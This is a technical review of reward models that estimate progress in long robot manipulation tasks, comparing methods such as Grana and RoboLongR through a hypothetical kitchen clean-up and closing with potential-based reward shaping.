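Even at five frames a second, 147 frames last only about half a minute. Feng and colleagues finished ProcVLM's training on 13,688 recordings with carefully checked subtasks, but only 37 of those have twelve or more subtasks, as the kitchen clean-up does. Robometer has a different problem with long tasks, because it takes only eight frames at a time, spread from the start of the attempt to the current moment. At the end of the clean-up, these frames would be almost three minutes apart, so the robot could load a whole dish between two of them.

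One solution is to split the task and score each part as a separate short task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tried this on a real robot with a two-stage task. A VLM wrote the stages, and Robometer decided when the robot had finished the first. Practice with this reward raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 70%, while practice with RoboReward's scores left it at 20%, with 20 trials behind each figure. In the kitchen task, the scoring would have to switch stages eleven times instead of once, and a false report of success before any switch would move it to the next stage too early.

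A few examples of the new task can also help. On real robot tasks that ProcVLM had not been trained on, the correlation between its progress scores and the order of the frames in successful attempts was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 after training on one successful demonstration per task, while Robometer's stayed at 0.41. The same demonstrations made ProcVLM better at telling success from failure, but they helped much less without the earlier general training.

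### Labels that can go down

If all the progress labels rise, a model has no examples of what losing progress looks like. ReWiND, the earlier model that did worse than SARM on T-shirt folding, gets falling labels by playing parts of successful videos backwards. If the robot lowers a plate into the rack, the reversed clip shows the plate coming out, and the labels fall. Robometer's training also uses reversed clips.

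Reversing a video is easy, but many failures don't look like a success in reverse. A dropped plate falls much faster than a robot would lift it, and may break. Wiping a counter looks almost the same in both directions, so the model would get rising and falling labels for nearly identical videos. Zhang and colleagues warn that synthetic failures need to be physically plausible, or a policy could exploit their peculiarities.

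ARM, another reward model for long tasks, classifies each short stretch of an attempt as moving the task forward, changing nothing or moving it back. Adding up these gains and losses gives the total progress. Zhang and colleagues note that the errors can add up too. Suppose a model estimates progress in the kitchen clean-up once a second, when the average gain is 1/1,200 of the task. If it overestimates every gain by 10%, the final total will be too high by 0.1, or 1.2 subtasks. Random errors matter less because they partly cancel. Even if each estimate were typically off by as much as the average gain, the total would be off by only about 0.35 subtasks.

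*Grana* (Cao, Zheng et al., 2026) prevents this drift by fixing the score at the end of each subtask. Annotators mark where the subtasks end and whether each one succeeded. They also mark two kinds of bad execution. "Suboptimal" means the robot is doing poorly but hasn't lost progress, for example when it holds a screw out of line with its hole. "Regressed" means a physical failure, such as dropping the screw, has undone the work on the current subtask. Everything else counts as normal.

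The paper's main example is assembling a model airplane, a task with nine subtasks. The robot has finished six of them when it drops the screw it is inserting. It then picks up the drill, holds it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. The following table shows how four kinds of label would score this sequence.

| Label | Progress after the screw drops |
|---|---|
| Subtask boundaries only | Keeps rising, as if nothing had happened |
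| Execution quality only | Falls to 0 |
| Accumulated gains and losses | Falls slowly and stays near its earlier value |
| Boundaries and quality | Falls to 6/9, then rises when the robot recovers |

A score of 0 would mean that the robot had also lost the six finished subtasks. A slowly falling score makes the drop look unimportant, and if the robot struggled for long enough, the total could fall below 6/9 even though the earlier work was still intact.

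A program turns the annotations into a progress score p for the current subtask, using four rules:

1. Progress starts at 0, and returns to 0 during regressed execution.
2. If the robot completes the subtask, p reaches 1.
3. If a failure interrupts the try, p first rises to c × min(1, T/T_min), where T is how long the try lasted. For inserting the screw, c is 0.95 and T_min is 9 seconds.
4. Within a single try, normal execution earns progress 20 times as fast as suboptimal execution.

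In the example, the robot drops the screw after 8.3 seconds, by which time p has risen to 0.88 and the whole-task score to 0.76. After the drop, p falls to 0 and the whole-task score to 0.67. Both stay there for 19 seconds, including the time with the drill, because none of that movement gets the screw back into the hole. About 10 seconds later, the screw is in and the whole-task score is 7/9, or 0.78.

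The fourth rule gives a fumbled success different progress labels from a smooth one. Suppose the robot spends ten seconds moving a plate normally and another ten pushing it against the edge of the rack before it slides in. The normal part gets 95% of the progress and the pushing gets 5%. With elapsed-time labels, each part would get half.

Resetting p to 0 makes sense for a dropped screw, but not for every subtask. If the robot drops the cloth after wiping three quarters of the counter, that part is still clean. The third rule also needs measurements. Cao and colleagues collected more than 20 trials, including deliberate failures, to set c and T_min for the screw. The kitchen clean-up has seven different kinds of subtask, so the same procedure would take about 140 trials, including some in which the robot drops dishes.

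### The time needed for annotation

Cao and colleagues compared four ways of annotating the same 100 recordings. Twelve people did the annotation, and two reviewers checked each result. The table's last column gives the share of results that followed the instructions without revision.

| Annotation | Minutes of work per minute of video | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
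| Subtask boundaries only | 1.1 | 96% |
| Execution quality only | 1.4 | 90% |
| Boundaries and quality | 1.5 | 90% |

At these rates, annotators would need 7.5 hours to mark boundaries and quality in 15 recordings of the kitchen clean-up, compared with 13 hours to give numerical scores. Marking quality adds little time to marking boundaries. For attempts without mistakes, the boundaries alone produce the same labels, so annotators could mark quality only in attempts with mistakes.

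The acceptance rate shows that people can follow the instructions, but not that the resulting scores are right. Better evidence for the scores is that fine-tuning Robometer on these labels instead of its usual ones made it better at ranking good execution above poor execution, both for the airplane and for a toy car.

### How Grana finds its place in the task

Grana's input is a description of the task, an ordered list of its subtasks and camera images from eight moments around the one it is scoring. It uses a VLM with four billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, and works in two steps. First it selects the unfinished subtask from the list. Then it estimates the progress p on that subtask. The score for the whole task is

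P = (k + p)/K,

where k is the number of subtasks before the selected one and K is the total. This is SARM's formula with equal shares. But Grana selects subtasks by their written descriptions instead of from a fixed set, so a new subtask such as "add detergent" needs only a new line in the list.

Grana will sometimes select the wrong subtask, so its training covers that case. The correct value of p is 1 if the selected subtask comes too early in the list, because the robot has already finished it, and 0 if it comes too late. Suppose the kitchen robot is halfway through the third of twelve subtasks, loading the second dish. The table shows the score when Grana outputs the value of p it was trained to output.

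| Selected subtask | p | Score | Error in subtask units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dish | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Second dish (correct) | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Third dish | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fifth dish | 0 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

If p stayed at 0.5 for the wrong dishes, the errors would be 1, 1 and 3. The rule therefore helps most when Grana is off by one subtask and does little to correct a large mistake. When Grana adapts to a new task, its training also includes subtasks it selected itself, so it learns from its own mistakes.

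This depends on the descriptions being different. If the list calls all six dishes "a dish", the second step gets the same description for the second and third dishes, but the correct answer is 0.5 for one and 0 for the other. Numbering the dishes would remove the contradiction, but Grana would then have to count the dishes in the images.

### From 200 short tasks to longer ones

Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 tasks, most of them short, then tested it on 50 new tasks without giving it any examples of them. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for the next best model, Robometer. Training on 200 tasks instead of 15, with the same amount of computing, reduced Grana's error by 35%.

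Assembling a red toy car, which has up to ten subtasks, is the best test of whether this training carries over to longer tasks. The next table gives the same VLM's errors, measured in subtasks, with and without training on the 200 tasks, and with and without 15 labelled attempts at the car.

| Training | Selects the right subtask | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 3.07 |
| 200 tasks | 69% | 1.38 |
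| 15 attempts at the car | 93% | 0.50 |
| Both | 95% | 0.39 |

Training on short tasks clearly helped Grana with the car task, but training on 15 attempts at that task helped much more. An error of 1.38 subtasks is too large for most uses.

Most of that error comes from selecting the wrong subtask. The error fell from 1.38 to 0.49 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra selected the subtasks, with 87% accuracy, and Grana estimated only the progress within them. Neither model had seen any examples of the car. Grana's ability to estimate progress on short tasks therefore seems to transfer well to the subtasks of a longer one. It is weaker at identifying the current subtask, which short tasks rarely require.

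The researchers also tested Grana on four other assembly tasks, again after 15 labelled attempts at each. SARM, SARM2 and Robometer got the same attempts, while GPT-6 Astra got only the list of subtasks. Errors are in subtask units.

| Task | Subtasks (up to) | GPT-6 Astra | Best of SARM, SARM2 and Robometer | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
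| Airplane | 9 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 1.81 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Grana has the lowest error on every task. Its error on the task with the most subtasks is higher than on the circuit and the fire truck but lower than on the airplane and the red car, so error doesn't simply grow with the number of subtasks. That is encouraging for a kitchen clean-up with twelve subtasks. But each figure comes from only 24 to 30 attempts, and the airplane and the red car take three to five minutes, about a fifth as long as the clean-up. Evidence of progress also stays visible in these tasks, because a finished wing or wheel remains in view on the table.

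The correct scores in these tests follow the rules that Cao and colleagues designed for Grana's labels. The three other trained models learned from labels made the same way, at least for the airplane and the red car, so comparing them with Grana is reasonably fair for those two. GPT-6 Astra had no access to these rules, such as the one that returns a subtask's score to exactly 0 when a screw is dropped, so some of its error may come from using a different scoring convention.

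Pretraining on the 200 tasks also reduces how many examples a new task needs. For the airplane, pretrained Grana had an error of 0.31 with 15 labelled attempts, about the same as with 100 attempts and no pretraining. For the red car, 15 attempts with pretraining were better than 100 without it. If the same were true in the kitchen, pretraining would avoid annotating 85 recordings, which would take more than 40 hours. SARM2 benefited less. Pretraining reduced its error with 15 attempts but slightly increased it with 100, even though the researchers had matched its action types to the new subtasks by hand.

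A reward model needs fewer new examples to adapt to a different robot than to learn a task from scratch. After 10 recordings of a second robot assembling the same airplane, Grana's error was 0.45, compared with 0.56 for Robometer, the next best.

### Asking two questions instead of one

Dividing the estimate into two steps helps other models too. GPT-6 Astra's error was 1.58 subtasks when it estimated progress on the whole red car directly, but 0.52 when it first selected the subtask and then estimated progress within it. On this task, a general VLM with no examples did better than SARM, SARM2 and Robometer with 15 examples.

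The improvement also appears in smaller models. Cao and colleagues trained Grana's VLM on the airplane without any pretraining, once to estimate the whole task directly and once to estimate it in two steps. With 15 attempts, the error was 0.46 for the direct estimate and 0.38 for the two-step estimate. With 100 attempts, the errors were 0.36 and 0.31. More data narrowed the gap from 0.08 to 0.05, but the direct estimate was still less accurate.

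Two steps aren't always enough. On the Pupgo car, GPT-6 Astra's error was 1.81, more than three times its error on any other task. The longer list may explain this, since it offers more wrong choices and some are farther from the right one. Parts that look alike could also increase the error. Only one task was this long, so the results can't separate the two explanations, and both apply to a kitchen with six dishes.

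### Policies trained or guided by Grana

Cao and colleagues used Grana's scores in three ways. On two short tasks, inserting a star-shaped piece and moving tubes from a box to a rack, the scores served as rewards for learning from recorded attempts. On the airplane and the red car, the scores determined how strongly a policy should copy each action. On a toy tractor, they helped the robot choose actions during the attempt. The table gives successes out of total trials.

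| Use | Task | With Grana | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Star | 13/20 | 10/20 (best other reward) |
| Reward | Tubes | 8/12 | 5/12 (best other reward) |
| Weighted copying, round 1 | Airplane | 7/12 | 5/12 (unweighted) |
| Weighted copying, round 1 | Red car | 7/12 | 5/12 (unweighted) |
| Weighted copying, round 2 | Airplane | 9/12 | 6/12 (unweighted) |
| Weighted copying, round 2 | Red car | 8/12 | 5/12 (unweighted) |
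| Choosing actions | Tractor | 9/10 | 2/10 (policy alone) |

Grana had 100 labelled attempts each for the airplane and the red car, but no labelled examples of the star or the tubes.

Grana did better in every comparison, but mostly by only two or three trials. Together, the policies trained with weighted copying succeeded in 31 of 48 trials, and the unweighted ones in 21 of 48. This suggests that weighting helps, though chance could still explain a fair part of the difference. In the first round, copying weighted by SARM2 succeeded in 4 of 12 trials on the airplane and 5 of 12 on the car, no better than unweighted copying.

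The second round is more interesting for long tasks because all the new attempts in its training data succeeded, so a reward for success alone couldn't have distinguished between them. The weighted policies still did better than the unweighted ones. If the difference is real, the scores must have separated the useful parts of those attempts from the rest.

The difference on the tractor is too large to plausibly be luck. While the robot worked, a smaller version of Grana checked whether progress had stalled or the robot had jumped ahead in the list, for example by reaching for the drill before mounting a wheel. If either happened, the robot paused while another model generated four possible continuations, each with a short predicted video. Grana scored how each video ended, and the robot carried out the continuation with the highest score. The experiment compared this method only with no planning.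 Without a comparison to planning guided by a different score, it can't show how much of the improvement depends on Grana.

### The cost of scoring twenty minutes

Scoring a twenty-minute attempt at one query a second takes 1,200 queries. Grana takes 0.156 seconds per query on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The table below extends the published times and prices to the kitchen clean-up, assuming the queries run one after another.

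| Model | Time per query | Time per attempt | Fee per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grana | 0.156 seconds | About 3 minutes | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, two steps | 41.55 seconds | About 14 hours | About $134 |

The comparison leaves out the cost of the GPU that Grana runs on. An RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, would need about 9 minutes per attempt. Running queries in parallel would make GPT-6 Astra much faster but wouldn't reduce the fee.

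These amounts matter because training involves many attempts. A practice round in SPIRAL, the training loop built around SARM2, has 50 to 100 attempts. Grana would take about five hours to score 100 kitchen attempts. Scoring them with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $13,400, or about $7,200 with the combination in which it only selects the subtask. GPT-6 Astra is affordable for labelling a few attempts or checking another model.

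One query a second may also be too few. For weighted copying, Cao and colleagues compared the scores of neighbouring frames at 30 frames a second. At that rate, a twenty-minute attempt has 36,000 frames, and scoring them all would take Grana more than an hour and a half.

### What the formula assumes

Grana's formula assumes that the list of subtasks is in the right order. If the robot puts the leftovers away first, although they are eleventh on the list, Grana can overestimate its progress, as SARM does, or select the dishwasher door and give no credit for the leftovers. Cao and colleagues point out that the same model can work with different valid orders because the list is part of its input. That would help with a recorded attempt whose order is already known. During a live attempt, the robot's next step may not be known, and their experiments don't test a change of order after training.

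Giving each subtask an equal share is another assumption. It gives quick steps enough credit, but it makes the score depend on how someone wrote the list. The six dishes are worth half of the clean-up, but would be worth only 1/7 if they were listed as one subtask.

Like SARM's formula, this one also treats every subtask before the selected one as finished. Suppose the robot has opened the dishwasher, loaded all six dishes and added detergent, for a score of 8/12, or 0.67. A blue plate, the second dish on the list, then slides out of the rack. The correct score is now 7/12, or 0.58. If Grana selects closing the door, the score stays at 0.67, and if it selects the blue plate, the score drops to 0.17. No choice of subtask correctly represents the loss of just that plate, because the formula can't count one subtask as unfinished and later ones as finished.

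The order does help when the robot skips a step in plain view. In the airplane example, the label stayed at 6/9 while the robot held the drill to the hole, because the screw was visibly missing. If the kitchen robot shuts the dishwasher without adding detergent, Grana should likewise stay on the detergent step. But this works only while Grana's eight images include a view inside the dishwasher.

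## Keeping track of what has already been done

An image of a closed drawer doesn't show whether anything is inside. In the kitchen clean-up, the detergent is likewise hidden, and the dishes look alike. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat progress as dependent on the history of the attempt, and call for reward models that keep a record of which subtasks are completed, pending or invalidated.

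For the kitchen clean-up, such a record would give each of the twelve subtasks one of three statuses. A subtask is completed if the robot has done it and the result still holds. It is pending if the robot hasn't done it yet, and undone if something has since reversed the result, for example if a plate slides out of the rack. Pending and undone subtasks are both unfinished, but a reward may need to distinguish them so that reloading a plate doesn't earn full credit again.

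The dishwasher is supposed to be closed again after it's opened, so closing it shouldn't make the record mark the opening as undone. The other eleven results have to last until the end of the task. Reversing one of them can also spoil another. If someone puts a dirty plate back on the counter after the robot has wiped it, the robot has to wipe the counter again, but not if the person takes the plate to another room. The task graph can show which subtasks to recheck, but someone or something still has to check whether the counter is clean.

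As long as nothing comes undone, the task graph allows 266 combinations of finished subtasks, so a record of what has been done needs only nine bits. A reward machine stores such a record but relies on a separate detector for events, whereas the methods below try to build the record, or something equivalent, from the video.

### Demonstrations in the wrong order

*RoboLongR* trains a reward model to give a low score when an earlier step is missing. At each moment, the model uses the instruction and the images so far to estimate progress from 0 to 1. The training data consist of 1,760 successful demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks, plus 4,000 recordings of real robots.

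Successful demonstrations don't show a robot closing an empty drawer, so the researchers edit them to create mistakes. They cut a simulated demonstration into segments and, half the time, add a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. "Open the drawer, put the object in, close the drawer" becomes "open the drawer, close the drawer, put the object in". The movements within each segment are still correct, so only the order is wrong. The progress labels stay the same up to the swap and are 0 from there to the end.

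A model trained on these copies might learn to treat any abrupt cut as a mistake. To discourage this, the researchers make other copies that keep their original labels but in which a segment comes from a different successful demonstration of the same step. They also play parts of the real-robot recordings backwards, as ReWiND does.

Training has two rounds. The first uses segments of equal length and labels unedited demonstrations with (t/T)², the square of the elapsed-time label. In the second, the model's own predictions, rescaled to between 0 and 1, replace those labels. A program then places the cuts where the predicted progress curve bends most sharply, or uses five equal segments if it finds no sharp bend. It found sharp bends in 91% of cases for opening and closing tasks, but only 52% for tasks the paper classes as composition. Many swaps in the composition tasks may therefore have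 started or ended mid-movement.

The model has two forms of memory. A transformer relates the frames within a 100-frame window, which covers ten seconds on the real robot. A recurrent network carries information from one window to the next in a list of 512 numbers, which it updates during each attempt and resets before the next attempt.

After this training, the reward model guides policies on new tasks. Each policy first copies 20 demonstrations, then practises with the progress score as its reward at every step, so the robot can benefit from lingering in an unfinished state with a high score. The reward model also changes during practice. The program flags a failed attempt if its score ever passed 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, the program corrects the reward model with a single training step that pushes every score in those attempts towards 0.

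### What order training improved

The researchers tested RoboLongR on 18 simulated tasks that the reward model was not trained on. In nine of them, such as emptying a dishwasher, most steps have strict prerequisites. In the other nine, such as setting a table, the robot can do most steps in any order. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Training | Strict order | Flexible order | All 18 tasks |
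|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Practice with a sparse reward | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Practice with ReWiND | 23.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Practice with RoboLongR | 37.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 |

RoboLongR leads ReWiND by 14.2 points on tasks where order matters strongly and by 4.2 points where it is flexible. A reward that responds to missing prerequisites would be expected to produce this pattern, although the two groups of tasks also require different kinds of movement. On emptying the dishwasher, RoboLongR succeeded 42.0% of the time and ReWiND 27.3%. Another reward model used the same network as RoboLongR but was trained to predict the current stage, with a penalty when the predicted stage went backwards. Policies trained with that reward succeeded 20.1% of the time, so recognising stages and penalising backward predictions wasn't enough to match RoboLongR.

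To test the reward directly, the researchers made a reordered copy of each of 180 new demonstrations. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND and 50% expected from guessing. Learning about order only slightly reduced accuracy on correct demonstrations, where RoboLongR's mean squared error was 0.023 and ReWiND's was 0.021.

The 90% figure probably overstates how well RoboLongR would detect a real mistake. In the edited drawer video, the drawer is shut at the end of one segment and open at the start of the next. RoboLongR was trained on videos with such jumps, so it could rank the videos correctly by detecting them. Replacing a segment with the same step from another demonstration lowered its average score by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering, so a cut alone doesn't explain the larger drop. But those replacements match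 the scenes before and after them, so they don't create the same impossible jumps. In a few unedited recordings of real failures, RoboLongR separated good attempts from bad ones more clearly than ReWiND did. However, its score still rose slightly when a failed attempt at wiping a board ended with a scene that looked finished.

On a real robot, policies trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, and those trained with ReWiND succeeded in 10 of 40. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The gap was widest for storing an object in a drawer (7 successes in 10 trials against 2) and narrowest for wiping a board (7 against 5). The other two tasks were putting a stack of cups in a basket and building an arch from three blocks.

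Removing one component at a time shows where the simulated gains came from.

| Version | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Full RoboLongR | 31.8% |
| Without reordered demonstrations | 24.3% |
| Without correction after failures | 28.4% |
| With one training round instead of two | 28.8% |
| Without recurrent memory | 28.9% |
| Without the schedule of policy stages | 29.8% |

The reordered demonstrations matter most, while the recurrent memory adds 2.9 points. The memory could add little more because an attempt lasts at most 500 steps, and the 100-frame window already covers a fifth of that. The kitchen clean-up is 24 times as long, so it would depend much more on the recurrent memory.

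### Valid work that scores zero

The researchers acknowledge that the reordered demonstrations can penalise valid alternatives. This would happen often in the kitchen. Suppose the segments match the twelve subtasks in the order open, six dishes, detergent, close, start, leftovers, wipe. The method can swap any two neighbours except the first pair, which gives ten possible swaps. Five of these swap two dishes, one swaps the last dish with the detergent, and one swaps starting the machine with putting the leftovers away. All seven produce valid orders, but the method labels them 0 from the swap onwards.

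A task graph would identify the three swaps that break a rule: closing before adding detergent, starting before closing, and wiping before putting the leftovers away. Restricting the edits to those three would remove the false penalties, but someone would have to supply the graph, and RoboLongR was designed to work without one.

Labels of 0 until the end can also teach the model that mistakes are permanent. If the robot closes the dishwasher without detergent, then opens it, adds the detergent and closes it again, it has recovered, but a model trained on the reordered copies may still keep the score near 0.

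The correction after failures has a similar weakness, which the researchers also acknowledge. It doesn't take into account where an attempt failed, so it lowers the scores for the whole attempt. A robot that does eleven kitchen subtasks properly and then fails to wipe the counter deserves a high score just before the end. The first-round labels would give it (11/12)², or 0.84, well above the threshold of 0.65. Three such attempts in a row would trigger a correction that reduces the credit for loading the dishes. On the simulated tasks, the correction still did more good than harm. It might work better in a long task if it lowered only the scores after the first failed subtask, but that would require a detector for each subtask.

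### Longer videos, learned states and checklists

A scorer can also remember more by taking in a longer stretch of video. In *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared this with keeping written notes by training two versions of a VLM to estimate progress in real first-person videos. One received the whole video so far, and the other received only the latest two seconds and its own notes about what came before. As the videos got longer, the full-video version fell further behind the other in accuracy, and its response time grew almost in proportion to the video's length. The note-taking version's response time stayed constant.

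Video models can reduce computation by compressing the frames or skipping most of them. *MEM*, the policy of Torne and colleagues, compresses up to 18 frames covering 54 seconds. Taking 32 frames from the full twenty-minute clean-up would leave more than half a minute between them. In *MemER* (2025), a policy that selected important frames by their content did better than policies given the most recent 8 or 32 frames on three real-robot tasks, one of which required counting scoops of ingredients.

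Selected frames also preserve evidence that may later disappear. In one task in *KeyMemVLA* (2026), a robot weighs four boxes, puts each one back and then selects the heaviest. The method keeps four images from a 1,316-frame run, which is enough to preserve the measurements. A kitchen scorer could likewise keep an image of the detergent in its compartment before the robot shuts the door.

A learned state, such as RoboLongR's list of 512 numbers, takes up the same space however long the attempt lasts. Nobody has to specify what it should contain, but the network has to learn what to keep. RoboLongR passes the state from one 100-frame window to the next, but during training it doesn't pass errors back between windows. The network therefore can't learn directly from a wrong score in the fifteenth minute what it should have stored in the second minute. *Chronos* (2026) identifies the same limitation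 in MTIL, an earlier policy with a learned memory.

One remedy is to train the memory on questions about the past. *Mem4Act* (2026) does this for a policy and also trains the memory to reconstruct visual features of key frames. The policy succeeded in 81.5% of trials on four real tasks, but in only 49.9% and 61.0% on two benchmarks designed to test memory.

*MOST* tests more directly what a learned memory should retain. It compares a policy without memory, one with a memory of past images, and one whose memory also learns to predict the current subtask, the state of each relevant object and what will come next. The comparison uses three simulated household tasks, with 30 attempts at each. "Furthest progress" is the average of the highest progress reached in each attempt.

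| Policy | Success | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 20.8% |
| Memory of images | 0% | 28.8% |
| Memory trained on subtasks and object states | 6.7% | 42.2% |

Remembering images helped, but training the memory on the state of the task helped more. The success rate is still very low, at six of 90 attempts. The best policy succeeded once in 30 attempts at cleaning and storing things after a meal, the task most like the kitchen clean-up. Training also required labels for subtasks and object states, though the trained policy doesn't need them.

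A checklist stores the task state in words. R²VLM, the note-taking model of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, begins with a list of steps inferred from the instruction. After each short clip, it updates the list to show which steps are complete and which remain, then estimates progress from the share completed. It can also revise the steps themselves, as it did in one example after seeing someone wash spinach, which its original plan hadn't included.

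R²VLM's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.2 in simulated household tasks and 19.3 in the real videos. Its estimate fell within the correct step 92% of the time in simulation and 32% in the real videos. The researchers attribute the drop partly to cluttered scenes and partly to people doing the same task in different ways, and the kitchen clean-up has both problems.

R²VLM's scores have also served as a reward. In simulated tasks of two to five steps, training with this reward raised the share of completed tasks from 42% to 50%, while training with a reward for each completed step left it at 42%. But on the five-step tasks, it stayed at 23% with either reward.

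A checklist also has more chances to go wrong during a long attempt. R²VLM updates its list about eleven times in an average simulated video. With the same four-second clips, the kitchen clean-up would need 300 updates, each starting from the previous list. R²VLM's training labels also never decrease, so it was trained on no examples of a completed step becoming undone.

*MEM*, by Torne and colleagues, combines its 54 seconds of video with a short written summary, such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter", which it rewrites as the task proceeds. Both were essential in its kitchen tests. Without the summary, the robot could lose track of the recipe or leave a cabinet open.

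A plain list of all past instructions worked much worse than the summary. In the demonstrations, "pick up bowl" usually appears once, but a struggling robot may receive that instruction three times before it succeeds, which makes the list unlike anything in the training data. The list would be an even poorer basis for a reward. A scorer needs a record of what the robot has done, and with only a list of instructions it could count three attempts to load one plate as three loaded plates.

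Systems also differ in when they update the record. The memory policy in *RMBench* (2026) plans only when a classifier detects the end of a subtask, which would mean about twelve updates in the kitchen instead of hundreds. *Goal2Skill* (2026) also checks the robot's work during a subtask, and records failed attempts as well as completed steps. It uses the remaining plan to choose what to store, so it could note where the detergent is before the robot needs it. Updating less often saves computing time, but the system may not notice if someone removes a plate while the robot is doing something else.

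The next table gives the lengths of the tests. The two systems that estimate progress have much shorter tests than the two policies.

| Work | Memory | Use | Length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboLongR* | 100 frames and a learned state | Reward | At most 500 steps, or 50 seconds at ten steps a second |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | Written checklist | Progress and reward | Videos averaging 48 seconds (simulated) and 22 seconds (real) |
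| *MOST* | Learned memory of task state | Policy | Demonstrations averaging 3.8 minutes |
| Torne and colleagues | 54 seconds of video and a written summary | Policy | Up to 15 minutes |

A memory that works for a policy may not be accurate enough for a reward. A policy can recover from a wrong entry by looking again, but a reward based on that entry gives the robot a false training signal. Long tasks also remain hard for policies to finish. *Don't Drop the BATON* notes that on RoboMemArena, a set of household tasks lasting about a thousand steps, every reported policy completes far more stages than full tasks.

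### A plate removed after fifteen minutes

Suppose the kitchen robot spends 100 seconds on each subtask. It opens the dishwasher, puts the leftovers in the fridge, loads the six dishes and adds detergent. After fifteen minutes, it has finished nine of the twelve subtasks, which gives it a score of 0.75. While the dishwasher is still open, someone takes the blue plate out and leaves the room with it.

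The correct score is now 8/12, or 0.67. The blue plate no longer counts as done, but the other five dishes, the detergent and the leftovers still do. The robot shouldn't get credit for closing the door until the plate is back. The table shows what each kind of memory would probably report, judging by its design.

| Memory | Just after the removal | Two minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Last 54 seconds of video | A lower score, if the camera caught the removal | Five dishes if the rack is in view, but no record of the sixth or the detergent |
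| Learned state | A lower score, if training included similar losses | A single number that doesn't identify the missing plate |
| Checklist | 8/12, with the blue plate undone | Still 8/12 |
| Checklist that missed the removal | 9/12 | Still 9/12 |

The video window accurately shows recent events, but two minutes later it no longer contains the detergent or the removal. If the rack is in view, the model can detect five dishes, but it needs a list or an earlier image to determine that there should be six.

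The learned state is the hardest to predict. Lifting a plate out looks roughly like loading it in reverse, and RoboLongR was trained on reversed videos, so its score might fall by about the right amount. Or the model might treat the removal as a step in the wrong order and keep the score near 0 for the rest of the attempt, even after the robot puts the plate back. Since the model outputs only a number, an operator couldn't easily tell which had happened.

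Of these designs, only a checklist can directly represent the loss of one plate without changing its other entries. It can also stay wrong the longest. If the camera was pointing at the fridge when the plate was removed, the list still shows six loaded dishes, and the scorer will reward the robot for closing and starting the dishwasher.

The scorer could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the scene before any step that hides the evidence. For example, it could count the dishes in the rack just before the robot closes the door. A count of five instead of six would show that a plate is missing, even if no camera recorded its removal. After the door is shut, the robot would have to open it again for the scorer to find the mistake.

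## Turning scores into a training reward

Even if a reward model scores every moment of the kitchen clean-up correctly, a robot trained with it could still learn to stop just before the end or to load the same dish repeatedly. This is because the training algorithm learns from rewards computed from the scores, and the behaviour that gets the most total reward depends on how those rewards are computed.

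### Three ways to pay for progress

The simplest rule makes the reward at each step equal to the current score, as RoboLongR does. Suppose the robot has reached 0.9 and could finish with one more step, which would end the attempt. Finishing at once earns 1. Waiting for 500 steps (50 seconds) with a discount of 0.99 earns

0.9 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^499) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^500)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 89.

The robot learns to wait because it stops receiving rewards when it finishes. A bonus of 90 for finishing would outweigh the lost reward, but the bonus has to grow as the discount approaches 1. At a discount of 0.9999, waiting forever is worth 9,000. Another solution is to keep giving the robot a reward of 1 per step after it finishes, until the time limit.

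Rewarding only increases in the score removes the robot's reason to wait. But each dish placed in the rack then gives a reward of 1/12, and taking it out carries no penalty. Without discounting, the robot can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly loading and unloading one dish, and twelve loadings give as much reward as the whole clean-up. If the score is noisy, the robot can collect reward without moving. A score that flickers between 0.50 and 0.51 from one step to the next gives a total reward of 1 in 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

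VLLR stops both of these exploits by rewarding only new highs, and StructRL stops the loading loop by giving credit only once. Under either rule, though, the only penalty for undoing work is the delay.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a rule that avoids all of these problems. It keeps the original task reward, such as 1 for a clean kitchen, and adds

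F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before a step, s′ the situation after it, and γ the discount. Φ is called the potential. It can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, including a progress score.

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each one as usual:

- First step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

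Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total after three steps is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and after T steps it is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The robot can't change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is its starting state. If γ^TΦ(s_T) is zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every attempt from s₀, so the best policy under the task reward is still the best.

This guarantee has several conditions:

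- The discount in F has to be the one that the training algorithm uses.
- Φ has to be zero when an attempt ends. (In an endless task, discounting removes the last term, provided that Φ stays within fixed bounds.)
- Φ has to depend only on the situation. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) lists later extensions to potentials that also depend on the action or the time.
- The task reward has to be right, since shaping preserves whatever goal it expresses.

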